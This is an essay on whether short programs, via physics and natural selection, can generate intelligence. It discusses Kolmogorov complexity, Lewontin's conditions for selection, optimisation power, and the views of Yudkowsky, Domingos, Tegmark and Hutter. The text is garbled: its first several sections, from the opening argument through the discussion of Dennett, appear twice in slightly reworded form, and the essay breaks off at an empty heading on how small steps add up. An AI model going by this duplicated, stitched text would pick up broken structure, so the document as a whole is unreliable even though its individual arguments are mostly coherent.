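# Whether short programs such as evolution can generate optimisation and intelligence

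## The argument from evolution and the terms it uses

The argument from evolution concerns how much information it takes to specify intelligence. Physicists can write down the known laws of nature in very little space, yet a universe that follows those laws has come to contain bacteria, forests and people who prove theorems. The human brain came from natural selection, the process in which organisms that leave more offspring pass on more of their traits, acting for several billion years on matter that only followed the laws of physics. Some writers on artificial intelligence conclude that a short computer program can generate intelligence. A bolder conclusion is that a compact theory of intelligence can be found, meaning a small set of principles that people can grasp and that both explain intelligent behaviour and help to build it.

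The bolder conclusion needs a premise that the modest one does not. The modest one takes three steps:

1. A short program is enough to specify the laws and the early state of the universe.
2. Running that program yields natural selection, with no further instructions.
3. Natural selection is an optimisation process (one that reliably reaches outcomes that rank high on some ordering and are rare among all possible outcomes), and it produced human intelligence.

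So some short program generates intelligence. Call this the existence claim. To get from there to a theory takes one more step:

4. Whatever a short program generates has compact principles that people can find.

So a compact theory of intelligence exists and is worth searching for. Call this the theory claim.

The existence claim follows from steps 1 to 3. If the program produces the universe, the universe produces natural selection and natural selection produces people, then the program produces people, and people are intelligent. "Generates" here means only that an intelligent being appears somewhere in the run, at some time, whether or not anyone could find it or had the computing power to run the program.

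Strictly speaking, step 1 and the existence of people would be enough to show that a short program can generate intelligence. A short program that generates the whole history of the universe generates everything in it, including the Eiffel Tower. Steps 2 and 3 add a mechanism, which a person can describe and which might work again from a different start. Without it, a brain might be a freak arrangement of atoms from which we could learn nothing about how brains come about.

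The Eiffel Tower example also shows a gap in the argument before the theory claim. Nobody infers from the brevity of physics that there is a compact theory of the Eiffel Tower to be found. Step 4 is a separate claim about what short programs produce, and steps 1 to 3 do not support it. A person can fully accept the existence claim and still think that searching for a compact theory is a waste of time.

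### Measuring how short a program is

"Short" needs a unit. The usual one is description length, also known as Kolmogorov complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given object, however long that program takes to run. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, credits the idea to three people who reached it independently in the 1960s: Ray Solomonoff, who was working on induction, Andrey Kolmogorov, on information, and Gregory Chaitin, on randomness. In symbols,

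$$K_U(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}$$

where $x$ is the object written as a string of bits, $U$ is a universal computer (one that can imitate any other), $p$ is a program for it and $|p|$ is the program's length.

The digits of pi look patternless, but a short program can generate them. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Simplicity May Drive Evolution's Speed* mentions a 133-character C program that generates the first 15,000. At eight bits a character, the program takes up 1,064 bits. The digits themselves take up about 50,000 bits, even with an efficient encoding for decimal digits. A monkey typing at random would therefore be far more likely to produce the program than the digits, though both are very unlikely.

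The 1,064 bits are only an upper bound, since somebody might find a shorter program, and no general method can determine whether a program is the shortest. Bédard proves this by contradiction. Suppose a program M could compute the description length of any string, meaning the length of the shortest program that prints it. We could then write a second program that runs M on one string after another until it finds a string whose description length exceeds some number B, and then prints that string. This second program consists of M, a few instructions and the number B, which takes roughly 2 log B bits. For a large enough B, the total is less than B bits. A program shorter than B bits would then print a string whose description length exceeds B, which is a contradiction, so M cannot exist.

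The pi program would have a different length in Java than in LISP, but description length can still be treated as a property of the digits, up to a constant, because of a result called the invariance theorem. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* states that the lengths of the shortest programs for an object in any two universal languages differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. For example, putting a Java interpreter written in LISP in front of the shortest Java program for an object gives a LISP program for the same object. Its length is that of the Java program plus that of the interpreter, and the interpreter is the same for every object. The same argument works from LISP to Java.

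The constant has no limit in principle, and *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) warns that this makes estimates for short strings unstable. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov's expectation that reasonable languages would agree to within hundreds of bits, which is negligible compared with the text of *War and Peace*. But it matters for a description of the universe as short as the one Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, suggested in his 2008 essay *Complexity and Intelligence*. His figure was about 500 bits, which a change of language could alter drastically. Even after such a change, the laws would still take vastly less room than a list of what they produce.

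That comparison is informative because few strings have short descriptions. There are fewer short programs than long strings, so most long strings have no short program. Bédard's count implies that fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Step 1 places the universe in a very small minority of possible objects, so it needs evidence from physics.

### Natural selection and intelligence

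The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the standard summary of natural selection in 1970, and Godfrey-Smith (2007) quotes it in full in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. Lewontin listed three conditions: individuals in a population differ from one another (variation), offspring resemble their parents in the respects that matter (heredity), and individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.

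Suppose that some wolves in a pack have longer legs than others. They catch prey that the others narrowly miss, so they raise more cubs, and the cubs inherit the long legs. One round of this changes little, but the process is a cycle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* stresses, and each round works on a population that earlier rounds have altered. For this to be selection, the long legs must also cause the extra cubs. If a landslide happens to bury the short-legged wolves, the next generation looks the same as it would after selection, but another landslide could easily bury the long-legged wolves instead. Biologists call such accidents drift, and the encyclopedia entry's 2008 version criticises the looser statements of the three conditions for failing to exclude them.

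The conditions exclude some cases, and Richard Dawkins used them in 1982 to argue against the idea that the Earth as a whole had evolved to regulate itself as an organism does. There is only one Earth and it does not reproduce, so selection has no population to act on.

Most important for the argument, the conditions don't require a goal, a designer or any particular material. *the algorithm of evolution*, a thesis text in the spirit of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1995 account, calls the process "substrate-neutral, mindless, and foolproof". Where things copy themselves with occasional errors, and some of the copies do better than others, evolution follows. This is the argument for the phrase "no further instructions" in step 2, and I find no fault with it as far as it goes.

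## The argument from evolution and the terms it uses

The argument from evolution concerns how much information it takes to specify intelligence. Physicists can write down the known laws of nature in very little space, yet a universe that follows those laws has come to contain bacteria, forests and people who prove theorems. Natural selection, the process in which organisms that leave more offspring pass on more of their traits, produced the human brain without a designer, over several billion years, from matter that only followed the laws of physics. Some writers on artificial intelligence conclude that a short computer program can generate intelligence. A bolder conclusion is that researchers can hope to find a compact theory of intelligence, meaning a small set of principles that people can understand and that explain intelligent behaviour and help to build it.

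The bolder conclusion needs a premise that the modest one does not. The modest one takes three steps:

1. A short program is enough to specify the laws and the early state of the universe.
2. Running that program yields natural selection, with no further instructions.
3. Natural selection is an optimisation process (one that reliably reaches outcomes that rank high on some ordering and are rare among all possible outcomes), and it produced human intelligence.

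So some short program generates intelligence. Call this the existence claim. To get from there to a theory takes one more step:

4. Whatever a short program generates has compact principles that people can find.

So a compact theory of intelligence exists and is worth searching for. Call this the theory claim.

The existence claim follows from steps 1 to 3, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of those steps. If the program produces the universe, the universe produces natural selection and natural selection produces people, then the program produces people, and people are intelligent. "Generates" here means only that an intelligent being appears at some place and time in the run, whether or not anyone could find it or get enough computing power to run the program.

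Strictly speaking, step 1 and the existence of people would be enough for the conclusion, because a short program that unfolds into the whole history of the universe generates everything in that history, including the Eiffel Tower. Without steps 2 and 3, though, a brain might be a freak arrangement of atoms. Those steps add a mechanism that a person can describe and that might work again from a different start.

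The Eiffel Tower example also shows a gap in the argument before the theory claim. Nobody infers from the brevity of physics that there is a compact theory of the Eiffel Tower to discover. Step 4 is a separate claim about what short programs produce, and steps 1 to 3 do not support it. A person can fully accept the existence claim and still think that searching for a compact theory is a waste of time.

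### Measuring how short a program is

"Short" needs a unit. The usual one is description length, or Kolmogorov complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given object, however long that program takes to run. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, credits the idea to three people who reached it independently in the 1960s: Ray Solomonoff, who was working on induction, Andrey Kolmogorov, on information, and Gregory Chaitin, on randomness. In symbols,

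$$K_U(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}$$

where $x$ is the object as a string of bits, $U$ is a universal computer (one that can imitate any other), $p$ is a program for it and $|p|$ is the program's length.

A short program can generate the digits of pi, for example, even though they look patternless. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Simplicity May Drive Evolution’s Speed* mentions a 133-character C program that generates the first 15,000 digits. At eight bits per character, the program takes up 1,064 bits, while the digits themselves take up about 50,000. A monkey typing at random would therefore be far more likely to produce the program than the digits, though both are unlikely.

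The 1,064 bits are only an upper bound, since a shorter program might exist, and no general method can determine whether a given program is the shortest. Bédard proves this by contradiction. Suppose a program M could compute the description length of any string. A second program could then run M on one string after another until it found a string whose description length exceeded some number B, and print that string. The second program consists of M, a few instructions and the number B, which takes roughly 2 log B bits to write down. For a large enough B, the whole program is shorter than B bits, yet it prints a string that no program that short can print. This is a contradiction, so M cannot exist.

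The pi program would have a different length in Java than in LISP, but description length can still be treated as a property of the digits because of the invariance theorem. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* states that the lengths in any two universal languages differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. A Java interpreter written in LISP, followed by the shortest Java program for an object, is a LISP program for the same object. Its length is that of the Java program plus that of the interpreter, and the interpreter is the same for every object. The same argument works in the other direction.

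The constant has no limit in principle, and *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) warns that this makes estimates for short strings unstable. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov's expectation that reasonable languages would agree to within hundreds of bits. A difference of that size is negligible for the text of *War and Peace*, but it matters for the universe if its description is as short as some people think. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, suggested about 500 bits in his 2008 essay *Complexity and Intelligence*, and a change of language could alter a figure like that drastically. Even so, the laws would take vastly less room than a list of what they produce.

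That comparison is informative because there are too few short programs to describe most long strings. Bédard's count implies that fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Step 1 therefore puts the universe in a very small minority of possible objects, a claim that needs evidence from physics.

### Natural selection and intelligence

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the most familiar summary of natural selection in 1970, which *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) quotes. It has three conditions: individuals in a population differ from one another (variation), offspring resemble their parents in the respects that matter (heredity), and individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.

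Suppose some wolves in a pack have longer legs than others. They catch prey that the others narrowly miss, so they raise more cubs, and the cubs inherit the long legs. One round of this changes little, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* explains that the process is a cycle, so each round works on a population that earlier rounds have altered. This is selection only if the long legs cause the wolves to raise more cubs. If a landslide happened to bury the short-legged wolves, the next generation would look the same as it would after selection, but a second trial could easily go the other way. Biologists call such accidents drift, and the encyclopedia's 2008 version points out that looser statements of the three conditions for selection (variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction) fail to exclude them.

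The conditions exclude some things, and Richard Dawkins used them in 1982 to argue against the idea that the Earth as a whole had evolved to regulate itself as an organism does. There is only one Earth and it does not reproduce, so selection has no population to act on.

Most important for the argument, Lewontin's conditions don't require a goal, a designer or any particular material. *the algorithm of evolution*, a thesis text that follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1995 account, calls the process "substrate-neutral, mindless, and foolproof". Evolution follows wherever things copy themselves with occasional errors and some of the copies do better than others. This is good support for the phrase "no further instructions" in step 2, once something is copying itself. Lewontin's conditions don't explain how the first such thing arose from chemistry. They also don't imply that evolution,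 once started, will produce intelligence, and step 3 states only that it did so on Earth.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a definition of intelligence that would fit people, dogs and machines. They compared ten definitions by psychologists and found three common features, which were an individual dealing with an environment, some kind of success in doing so, and an ability to adapt to situations that nobody could wholly foresee. In their summary, intelligence is how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments. This definition does not mention reasoning, planning or memory. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities, and other capacities, including some that humans lack, might have the same effect.

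Two of their remarks bear on step 3. The first is that trying a vast number of possible solutions may eventually work while requiring hardly any intelligence, so they tie intelligence to learning as quickly as the problem allows. By that standard natural selection is not very intelligent, but the argument only requires its product to be. The second is a joke that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth if success were measured by number of offspring. Natural selection does favour leaving more offspring. It produced intelligence in the lineages where intelligence helped with that, but most lineages evolved other traits instead.

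Legg and Hutter also give a mathematical version of the definition, which they motivate by Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link they draw between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The argument from evolution needs only the verbal definition, so this dispute does not affect it.

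### Short to write, cheap to run, easy to understand

The word "simple" causes more confusion than any of these terms. It can mean that a program is short, that it takes little computation to run, or that people can easily understand what it does and why, and a program can have one of these properties without the others.

Bédard gives an example of a program that fits on one line but quickly becomes infeasible to run. It starts with 2 and repeatedly raises 2 to the power of the previous result, until the tower of exponents has k twos in it. A tower of five twos gives a number with 65,537 binary digits, which is manageable. With six, the count of binary digits is itself nearly twenty thousand decimal digits long, and no computer that fits in the observable universe could store the output.

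Another of his examples is a short program whose code is easy to follow but whose behaviour is hard to predict. It checks whether each even number from four upwards is the sum of two primes, and halts if it finds one that is not. Knowing whether it halts would mean knowing whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, a question mathematicians have been trying to settle since 1742.

Steps 1 to 3 concern only what is short to write. Description length excludes running time by definition, so the existence claim could be true even if the program took longer than the age of the universe to produce a single thought. The theory claim is about what people can understand and, since a theory should help them build intelligent things, partly about what they can run in practice. The argument therefore switches from one sense of "simple" to another at step 4.

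We can understand something without having a short program that generates it. Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection can be stated briefly and explain a great deal about wolves, but they don't contain enough information to produce one. A compact theory of intelligence might be similar. If so, the failure to find a short program that thinks would not refute the claim that such a theory exists.

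### Who has used the argument

Yudkowsky's essay contains only steps 1 to 3. It answers an objection to self-improving machines. A program sealed off from the world cannot raise its own description length, because everything it computes is already implicit in its code, and the objectors inferred that it could not become more intelligent either. Yudkowsky replied that taking in random bits also raises description length, but teaches no mathematics. He imagined a program of a few hundred bits that unfolds into a universe full of civilisations. The first minds in that universe, he wrote, came from natural selection, which made them by the rule "keep what works" and had itself "popped out of the laws of physics". He took the laws of our own universe to be about as compact as the program. He thus made the existence claim, but did not infer that a compact theory of those minds exists.

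In 2015, Michael Nielsen asked whether intelligence has a simple theory in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. By "simple" he meant a set of principles that explains intelligence. He relied on an estimate of how little information the genome holds and on the history of science, rather than on running physics forward. Gravitation had explained the motions of planets and comets, and natural selection the variety of living things. Such successes are at least the right kind of evidence for step 4, though a list of them leaves out the phenomena for which nobody ever found a simple explanation. Nielsen doubted that anyone would find a program of under a thousand lines that implements artificial intelligence, but he recommended acting as though one existed, on the grounds that optimists discover more. The theory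 claim therefore has two parts, that a compact theory exists and that it is worth searching for, and one could be true without the other.

In his 2015 book *The Master Algorithm*, Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Washington, proposes that a single learning algorithm could derive all knowledge from data, and compares it to the Standard Model of particle physics. In a talk about the book at Google, he supported the idea with an argument from evolution. Engineers who want a machine that learns often copy the brain, the best learner they know. But evolution produced the brain, along with the body and every other form of life, so by some standards evolution is an even greater learning algorithm. People also know, at a high level, how it works. Individuals carrying different genomes are tested in the world, the fitter ones are more likely to become parents, and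 crossover and mutation produce the next generation. A computer can run the same process on strings of bits.

This version has an advantage over the four steps. Domingos does not have to infer that hidden principles exist, because the compact principle is natural selection, which biologists already know. But natural selection explains how brains came to exist, not how they think. It is also slow. In the same talk, Domingos listed evolution, experience, culture and computers as sources of knowledge, and said that each is orders of magnitude faster than the one before. He added that each of the main schools of machine learning, including the evolutionary one, has a proof that its algorithm can learn anything given enough data, but the amount needed could be very large. Evolution supports the claim that a learner can be short to write, but this does not show that such a learner could cure cancer,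 as Domingos wants.

In a 2015 interview with National Geographic, he called copying evolution one approach among several and said that a master algorithm would have to combine them. He told Inverse that there are reasons for and against his thesis and that the only way to settle it is to try.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, was unpersuaded. In his 2015 review for SIAM News, *Machine Learning and the Prospect of a Master Algorithm*, he notes that Domingos also argues from neuroscience, physics, statistics and computer science, and objects that the arguments use words like "data", "learning" and "algorithm" in different senses and so support different conclusions. The argument from neuroscience, for instance, starts from the uniform structure of the brain's cortex. Yet Domingos is willing to accept a master algorithm that combines the votes of very different algorithms,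 and a uniform cortex is, if anything, evidence against such a design. The objection also applies to the argument from evolution. Evolution's "data" are the births and deaths of whole organisms, and it "learns" how to build organisms that leave descendants. A program that reads patient records and proposes a treatment learns in a rather different sense, so evolution's success is weak evidence that a single algorithm could do both.

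## How short a description of the universe can be

Step 1 of the argument holds that a short program is enough to specify the laws and early state of the universe. Yudkowsky's figure of about 500 bits comes from a thought experiment in *Complexity and Intelligence*. A computer with unlimited memory starts from the laws of physics and simulates all of space, all of time and every branch into which quantum events may split the world. If space and time are continuous, it works to an absurdly large number of decimal places. He wrote that the description length of the whole output would be 500 bits, "or whatever the size of the true laws of physics". His main claim is that the output can be described as briefly as the laws themselves. He did not derive the figure of 500 bits, and his reasoning does not depend on it.

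The Earth has a longer description than the universe that contains it. A program that prints the whole universe needs only the laws of physics, while a program that prints the Earth alone must also specify where the Earth is. Similarly, a short formula generates the whole Mandelbrot set, a fractal, but describing a particular swirl in it also requires the swirl's coordinates.

Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to evolution. Suppose a program defines an artificial biology, breeds 10^44 organisms (one estimate of how many have ever lived on Earth), makes them compete and prints the highest scorer after a fixed number of generations. The winner may have an intricate body that took a trillion years to evolve, but its shortest description is no longer than the program, because running the program produces it. A few million random edits to the organisms along the way would lengthen the description,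 because it would have to include the edits. Edits that followed a rule would add only the length of the rule. So an intricate organism is not in itself evidence that a lot of information went into making it.

In his largest example, a 400-bit program unfolds into a universe full of civilisations. Once a civilisation has spread between galaxies, the program flashes a message across the sky containing a problem, instructions for replying and a threat to destroy everyone if the answer is wrong. The civilisation that has to answer, including everything it has learned, has a description length of 400 bits.

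### The bound and a worked example

Yudkowsky wrote that a closed system without true randomness can never increase in description length. This is correct for a complete history but slightly wrong for a snapshot. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, give the exact version for any system that follows a computable rule:

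$$K(M_t) \le K(S) + K(M_0) + K(t) + O(1)$$

Here $S$ is the rule, $M_0$ the starting state and $M_t$ the state after $t$ steps. The bound holds because we can write a program for $M_t$ by combining the shortest descriptions of $S$, $M_0$ and $t$ with instructions to run the rule for $t$ steps and print the result. The shortest program for $M_t$ cannot be longer than this one. The $O(1)$ is the length of the added instructions, which are the same for every system.

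The term for $t$ is necessary. After $t$ steps, the state of a program that counts upwards is the number $t$, and most numbers have no description much shorter than their own digits. But the term grows slowly, since doubling the running time adds only about one bit.

If the laws of physics and the early state of the universe take 500 bits to describe, one planet at one moment can be specified in about 900 bits, or about 112 characters of plain text. The other 400 bits give the time and the place. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, or 4.35 × 10^17 seconds. If one step lasts a Planck time (5.4 × 10^-44 seconds, roughly the shortest interval to which current physics applies), about 8 × 10^60 steps have passed, and a number of that size takes about 202 bits to write down. The observable universe has about 7 × 10^19 times the Earth's radius, so it has room for about 3 × 10^59 Earth-sized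 regions, and picking out one of them takes about 198 bits.

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, found a way to specify a person's location in fewer bits. He sorted all the stars that have ever existed by date of birth, so 75 bits are enough to pick out the Sun. Three more bits pick out the Earth among eight planets, and 33 pick out one person among seven billion. This scheme saves bits by skipping empty space, but the program then needs a test for what counts as a star.

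### What chance costs

These figures assume that the rule and the starting state determine everything that happens later, which is not the case in textbook quantum mechanics. In *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?* (1996), the physicist Max Tegmark considers a row of silver atoms, each with an even chance of showing "up" or "down" when its spin is measured. He calculates that if each measurement really has one random outcome, it adds one bit to the description of the universe. More generally, according to Hutter, when a theory only assigns probabilities, a full description of events needs the theory plus $\log_2(1/P)$ bits, where $P$ is the probability the theory assigned to what actually happened. For the observed history of the world, the number of extra bits is enormous.

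A list of random mutations quickly takes up many bits. Suppose a mutation changes one letter in a genome of three billion, and was equally likely to hit any letter and change it to any of the other three. Recording it takes about 33 bits, so a list of twenty such mutations is longer than Yudkowsky's laws of physics. Yudkowsky accepted the general point, writing that finding our Earth among all the quantum branches takes about as much information as listing the positions of its atoms.

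If chance is real, no short program prints our history and nothing else. But the existence claim only requires a short program that generates some intelligence. Such a program could run every branch, or replace chance with a deterministic process that only looks random.

### Running every branch

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997) describes a very short program that runs all possible programs, and with them every computable universe. To give every program time to run, it runs the first on every second step, the second on every second remaining step, and so on. Most of the individual universes have no short description, because each contains its own particular noise. The short program doesn't need to contain a description of that noise, because it generates all of it.

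Tegmark argues that ordinary quantum mechanics may already work like this:

1. Shortly after the big bang, the universe had a simple and highly symmetrical quantum state.
2. The uncertainty principle rules out a perfectly even spread of matter, so this state combined many slightly different spreads.
3. Gravity amplified the differences. Slightly denser regions pulled in more matter, and galaxies formed in different places in different branches.
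4. If the Schrödinger equation (the basic law of how quantum states change) always holds, all the branches still exist. In one of them the Earth formed here, in another a metre further north.
5. Contact with their surroundings stops large objects from showing their other branches, so each observer sees only one.

The full quantum state remains as simple as it was at the start, even though everyone inside it sees stars scattered irregularly across the sky. Tegmark compares this to the numbers between 0 and 1. A short program can describe the whole interval, but the digits of a typical number in it go on forever without a pattern.

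Tegmark says the argument fails if quantum states collapse to a single outcome at random. In a 2001 reply, *Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, Ćirković adds that it could also fail if branches influence one another or if black holes destroy information when they evaporate. Information loss in black holes doesn't seem to me to affect description length, because a rule that erases information is still a rule, and the later state still follows from the earlier one. Ćirković allows that Tegmark might answer this way if the true equation is deterministic. He also objects that physics deals only with the information visible within a branch. That may be right about physics, but the existence claim is about what a program can generate.

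If running everything were enough to credit a short program with generating intelligence, a program that only counts would qualify too. Hutter points out that writing the whole numbers in binary one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on) produces a string that contains every finite pattern, including a complete digital film of our universe if that film is finite. The counting program is even shorter than Schmidhuber's, but nobody would credit it with generating intelligence. Hutter therefore adds the bits needed to locate the observer to the length of each theory. Locating the film in the string takes as many bits as the film itself, so counting doesn't give a shorter description of our universe. By the same standard, a program that runs every branch deserves credit for minds only if some mind in it can be located with few bits.

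### Using a pseudo-random seed

The second way gives a single history and shows how little information it might take to find a mind. A pseudo-random generator is a short program that stretches a small number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Programmers who simulate evolution routinely use one to generate mutations. If every chance event in a simulated universe comes from such a generator, the laws, the starting state, the generator and the seed together describe the whole history.

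The seed has to lead to intelligent life, and the number of bits needed to write it depends on how rare such histories are. Suppose one history in a billion contains intelligence, and the generator's histories are a fair sample. Someone who tried seeds 1, 2, 3 and so on would expect to succeed after about a billion attempts, and a number of that size takes 30 bits to write. If the odds were one in 10^100, the seed would take about 332 bits, still fewer than Yudkowsky's laws take. Both odds are illustrations rather than estimates of how lucky evolution was. Even extreme luck would add little to the length of the program, although it could make the search for a seed hopeless in practice.

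Schmidhuber suspects that a short algorithm generates our universe, including what physicists take for noise. Hutter notes that anyone who found the algorithm could predict every apparently random quantum event. Nobody has found one, and there is a theoretical reason to doubt that it exists. Measurements on pairs of distant particles can agree in ways that a deterministic theory can reproduce only if the choice of measurement on one particle affects the result for the other. *Non-signaling deterministic models for non-local correlations have to be uncomputable* (2016) proves that if such a theory is computable, people could in principle use this hidden influence to send messages instantly. Relativity gives physicists strong reasons to think that this is impossible.

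*An All-Or-Nothing Flavor to the Church-Turing Hypothesis* (2017) shows that if the sequence of measurement choices is incompressible and nobody can signal, then no program can compute the results either. A defender of Schmidhuber could reply that in a computable universe the choices are computable too. But the existence claim doesn't need this defence, because animals in a simulated world could evolve on pseudo-random mutations whether or not a physicist there could use the pseudo-randomness to send messages.

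### Unknown laws, endless digits and the early state

Physicists don't yet have a complete set of laws, so nobody can measure the program's length. Hutter made a rough guess by treating the Standard Model of particle physics plus gravity as if it were complete. He allowed one page each for the equations and constants, the meaning of the symbols, and the underlying mathematics. A working simulation would take about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and he conjectured that the shortest version might be a tenth as long. That gives 16,000 to 160,000 bits, or 32 to 320 times Yudkowsky's figure. Hutter warned that the combined theories are probably inconsistent, and that it isn't clear how to get from the axioms to a simulation. He thought string theory would be no shorter, because its elegant equations need extra assumptions to yield our universe.

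Laws not yet discovered could lengthen or shorten this description. Schmidhuber gives a general reason to expect a short one. If the universe's program were picked at random, symbol by symbol, a short program would be far more likely than a long one. The regularity of the world so far fits a short program; his example is that dropped buttered bread hits the floor and never the ceiling. This argument depends on the assumption that something like a random draw decides which universe we find ourselves in, and I see no way to check that.

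Another objection is that the Standard Model has about 20 constants that physicists have to measure, and if even one of them has endless patternless digits, no finite program can contain it. Hutter replies that observations have finite accuracy, so a theory needs only finitely many digits to fit them. A hundred decimal digits for each of 20 constants would take about 6,600 bits.

Chaos makes the objection harder to dismiss, because small differences grow. A change in the thousandth digit of a constant could eventually change the weather, and with it which animals met and mated, so a program with shortened constants would produce a different history from ours. But the chemistry and the conditions for natural selection would be the same for all practical purposes. The missing digits would refute the existence claim only if they contained something that brains need. That is hard to believe,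 because brains work despite the constant jostling of their atoms.

The early state is a more serious problem. Physicists describe the early universe as having low entropy, but this does not necessarily mean it has a short description. Entropy here is the logarithm of the number of exact arrangements of particles that look alike from the outside. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) explains that the description length of a randomly chosen arrangement tends towards the entropy. Low entropy therefore means fewer arrangements to choose from, but specifying one of them may still take a huge number of bits. Cream floating on coffee has lower entropy than the two mixed together, yet an exact description of the molecules in a real cup would take more than 10^25 bits. Aaronson and his colleagues simulated a cup that does start simply,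 with cream in every cell of the top half and coffee in every cell of the bottom half. Whether the universe started like the simulated cup or the real one is an open question.

Tegmark assumes that the universe started simply. He suggests something like the vacuum state of a quantum field theory, which needs no further description once the theory is defined, but he admits that physicists know almost nothing about the first moments. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen makes a more detailed proposal in *Strong Determinism* (2022). He starts from the Past Hypothesis, the postulate that the universe began in a particular low-entropy condition. Many exact quantum states fit that condition, and he takes an even mixture of them all as the actual starting state. *The Cosmic Void* (2021) describes the resulting law as just as simple as the Past Hypothesis. If every quantum branch is real, the laws then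 allow exactly one history of all the branches together.

Chen's proposal shows that the early state could have a short description, but experiments may never be able to confirm it, because rival theories may make all the same predictions. One rival gives particles definite positions at all times. *The Wentaculus* (2022) acknowledges that the laws in that version do not fix the starting positions, so a full description would have to specify them too. The existence claim could still be supported by using a seed, as before. A program could use a pseudo-random generator to fill in an ordinary low-entropy state, which would produce a universe similar to ours but not identical to it.

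### Closed systems and intelligence

Yudkowsky wrote his essay in response to the objection that a sealed machine could not become more intelligent. If that objection were sound, it would also count against the existence claim, because a short program that generates a universe is itself a closed system.

The most careful version of the objection uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. No program can do this for all programs, and one that does it for every program up to some size must itself be at least about that long. The objectors conclude that a machine can solve more cases by becoming longer. Yudkowsky replies that this doesn't follow, because the theorem only limits what a machine of a given size can solve, and most machines fall far short of that limit. He wrote that he would be astonished if a machine with 500 internal states could solve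 the problem for all machines with up to 50.

Outside data would not obviously help either. If a light in the sky flashed the correct answers, a machine that couldn't already check them would have no reason to believe them, unless its builders had happened to make it trust that light. And with enough memory, a sealed machine could work through every possible sensory input and its own reaction to each, without adding to its description length.

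The 400-bit civilisation is the best counterexample. Picking out one of its enormous minds would take a description vastly longer than 400 bits, yet the whole civilisation can do everything that mind can, and more. Yudkowsky grants that a sealed system has some limit. For instance, it shouldn't be able to work out the longest time that any halting machine with 100 states can run. But this limit lies beyond anything a galaxy-spanning civilisation could do, so it doesn't prevent such a system from producing human intelligence.

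*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) is sceptical of self-improving AI, but it also does not base its case on this limit. It agrees that conservation of information "sets a ceiling" but does not determine which methods work below it. It argues instead that nothing makes a system improve if it only learns to match its own output. Improvement needs a standard that stays meaningful as the system changes, and some way to prove the system's current model wrong. Natural selection provides both inside a closed universe, because organisms whose bodies don't work leave fewer offspring.

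## How natural selection optimises and what it depends on

Step 3 of the argument calls natural selection an optimisation process, so the outcomes it reaches have to be rare as well as good. Testing this requires a way to measure rarity, and Yudkowsky proposed one in his essay *Optimization*. Rank all the possible outcomes, take the one that the process reached, and work out what share of them rank at least as high. The optimisation power, in bits, is

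$$-\log_2\left(\frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good}}{\text{number of possible outcomes}}\right)$$

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of someone who achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the share is a quarter and the power is two bits. If only one outcome in a million is at least that good, the power is about 20 bits, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million.

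Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10^29 atoms. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of those atoms would drive. Faster and safer cars are possible, so the Corolla is not optimal, but its designers still had to find an arrangement within that fraction.

For natural selection, the ordering is reproductive success in a given environment. Biologists can state this ordering before they see the result. If they could state it only afterwards, anything could count as optimised. Any sequence of thirty coin tosses had less than one chance in a billion of occurring, and anyone could claim afterwards that somebody wanted it. Yudkowsky's later essay *Measuring Optimization Power* excludes such cases by requiring that talk of a goal shorten the description of what happens. Selection meets this requirement. For example, a doctor who knows that a hospital uses a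 lot of one antibiotic can predict that resistant bacteria will spread there, without knowing which mutation will make them resistant.

Sometimes variants have no consistent fitness ordering. Male side-blotched lizards have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males take territory from blue ones, blue males guard their mates against yellow ones, and yellow males sneak past orange ones to mate. Each colour can spread at the expense of another, so the population may cycle through the three colours. Yudkowsky grants that a process is not optimising while it cycles like this. But for the same lizards' eyes and lungs, the ordering is steady enough for improvements to last.

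Readers of both essays objected that the measure ignores the number of attempts. A method that tries every possibility will find the best one, so it gets the highest score however long it takes. Yudkowsky answers by separating optimisation power from intelligence, which he defines as efficient optimisation. He would measure intelligence by dividing optimisation power by the resources used. For this reason he calls evolution stupid by human standards, even though human engineers cannot yet build a butterfly. Step 3 requires only optimisation power.

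### How small steps add up

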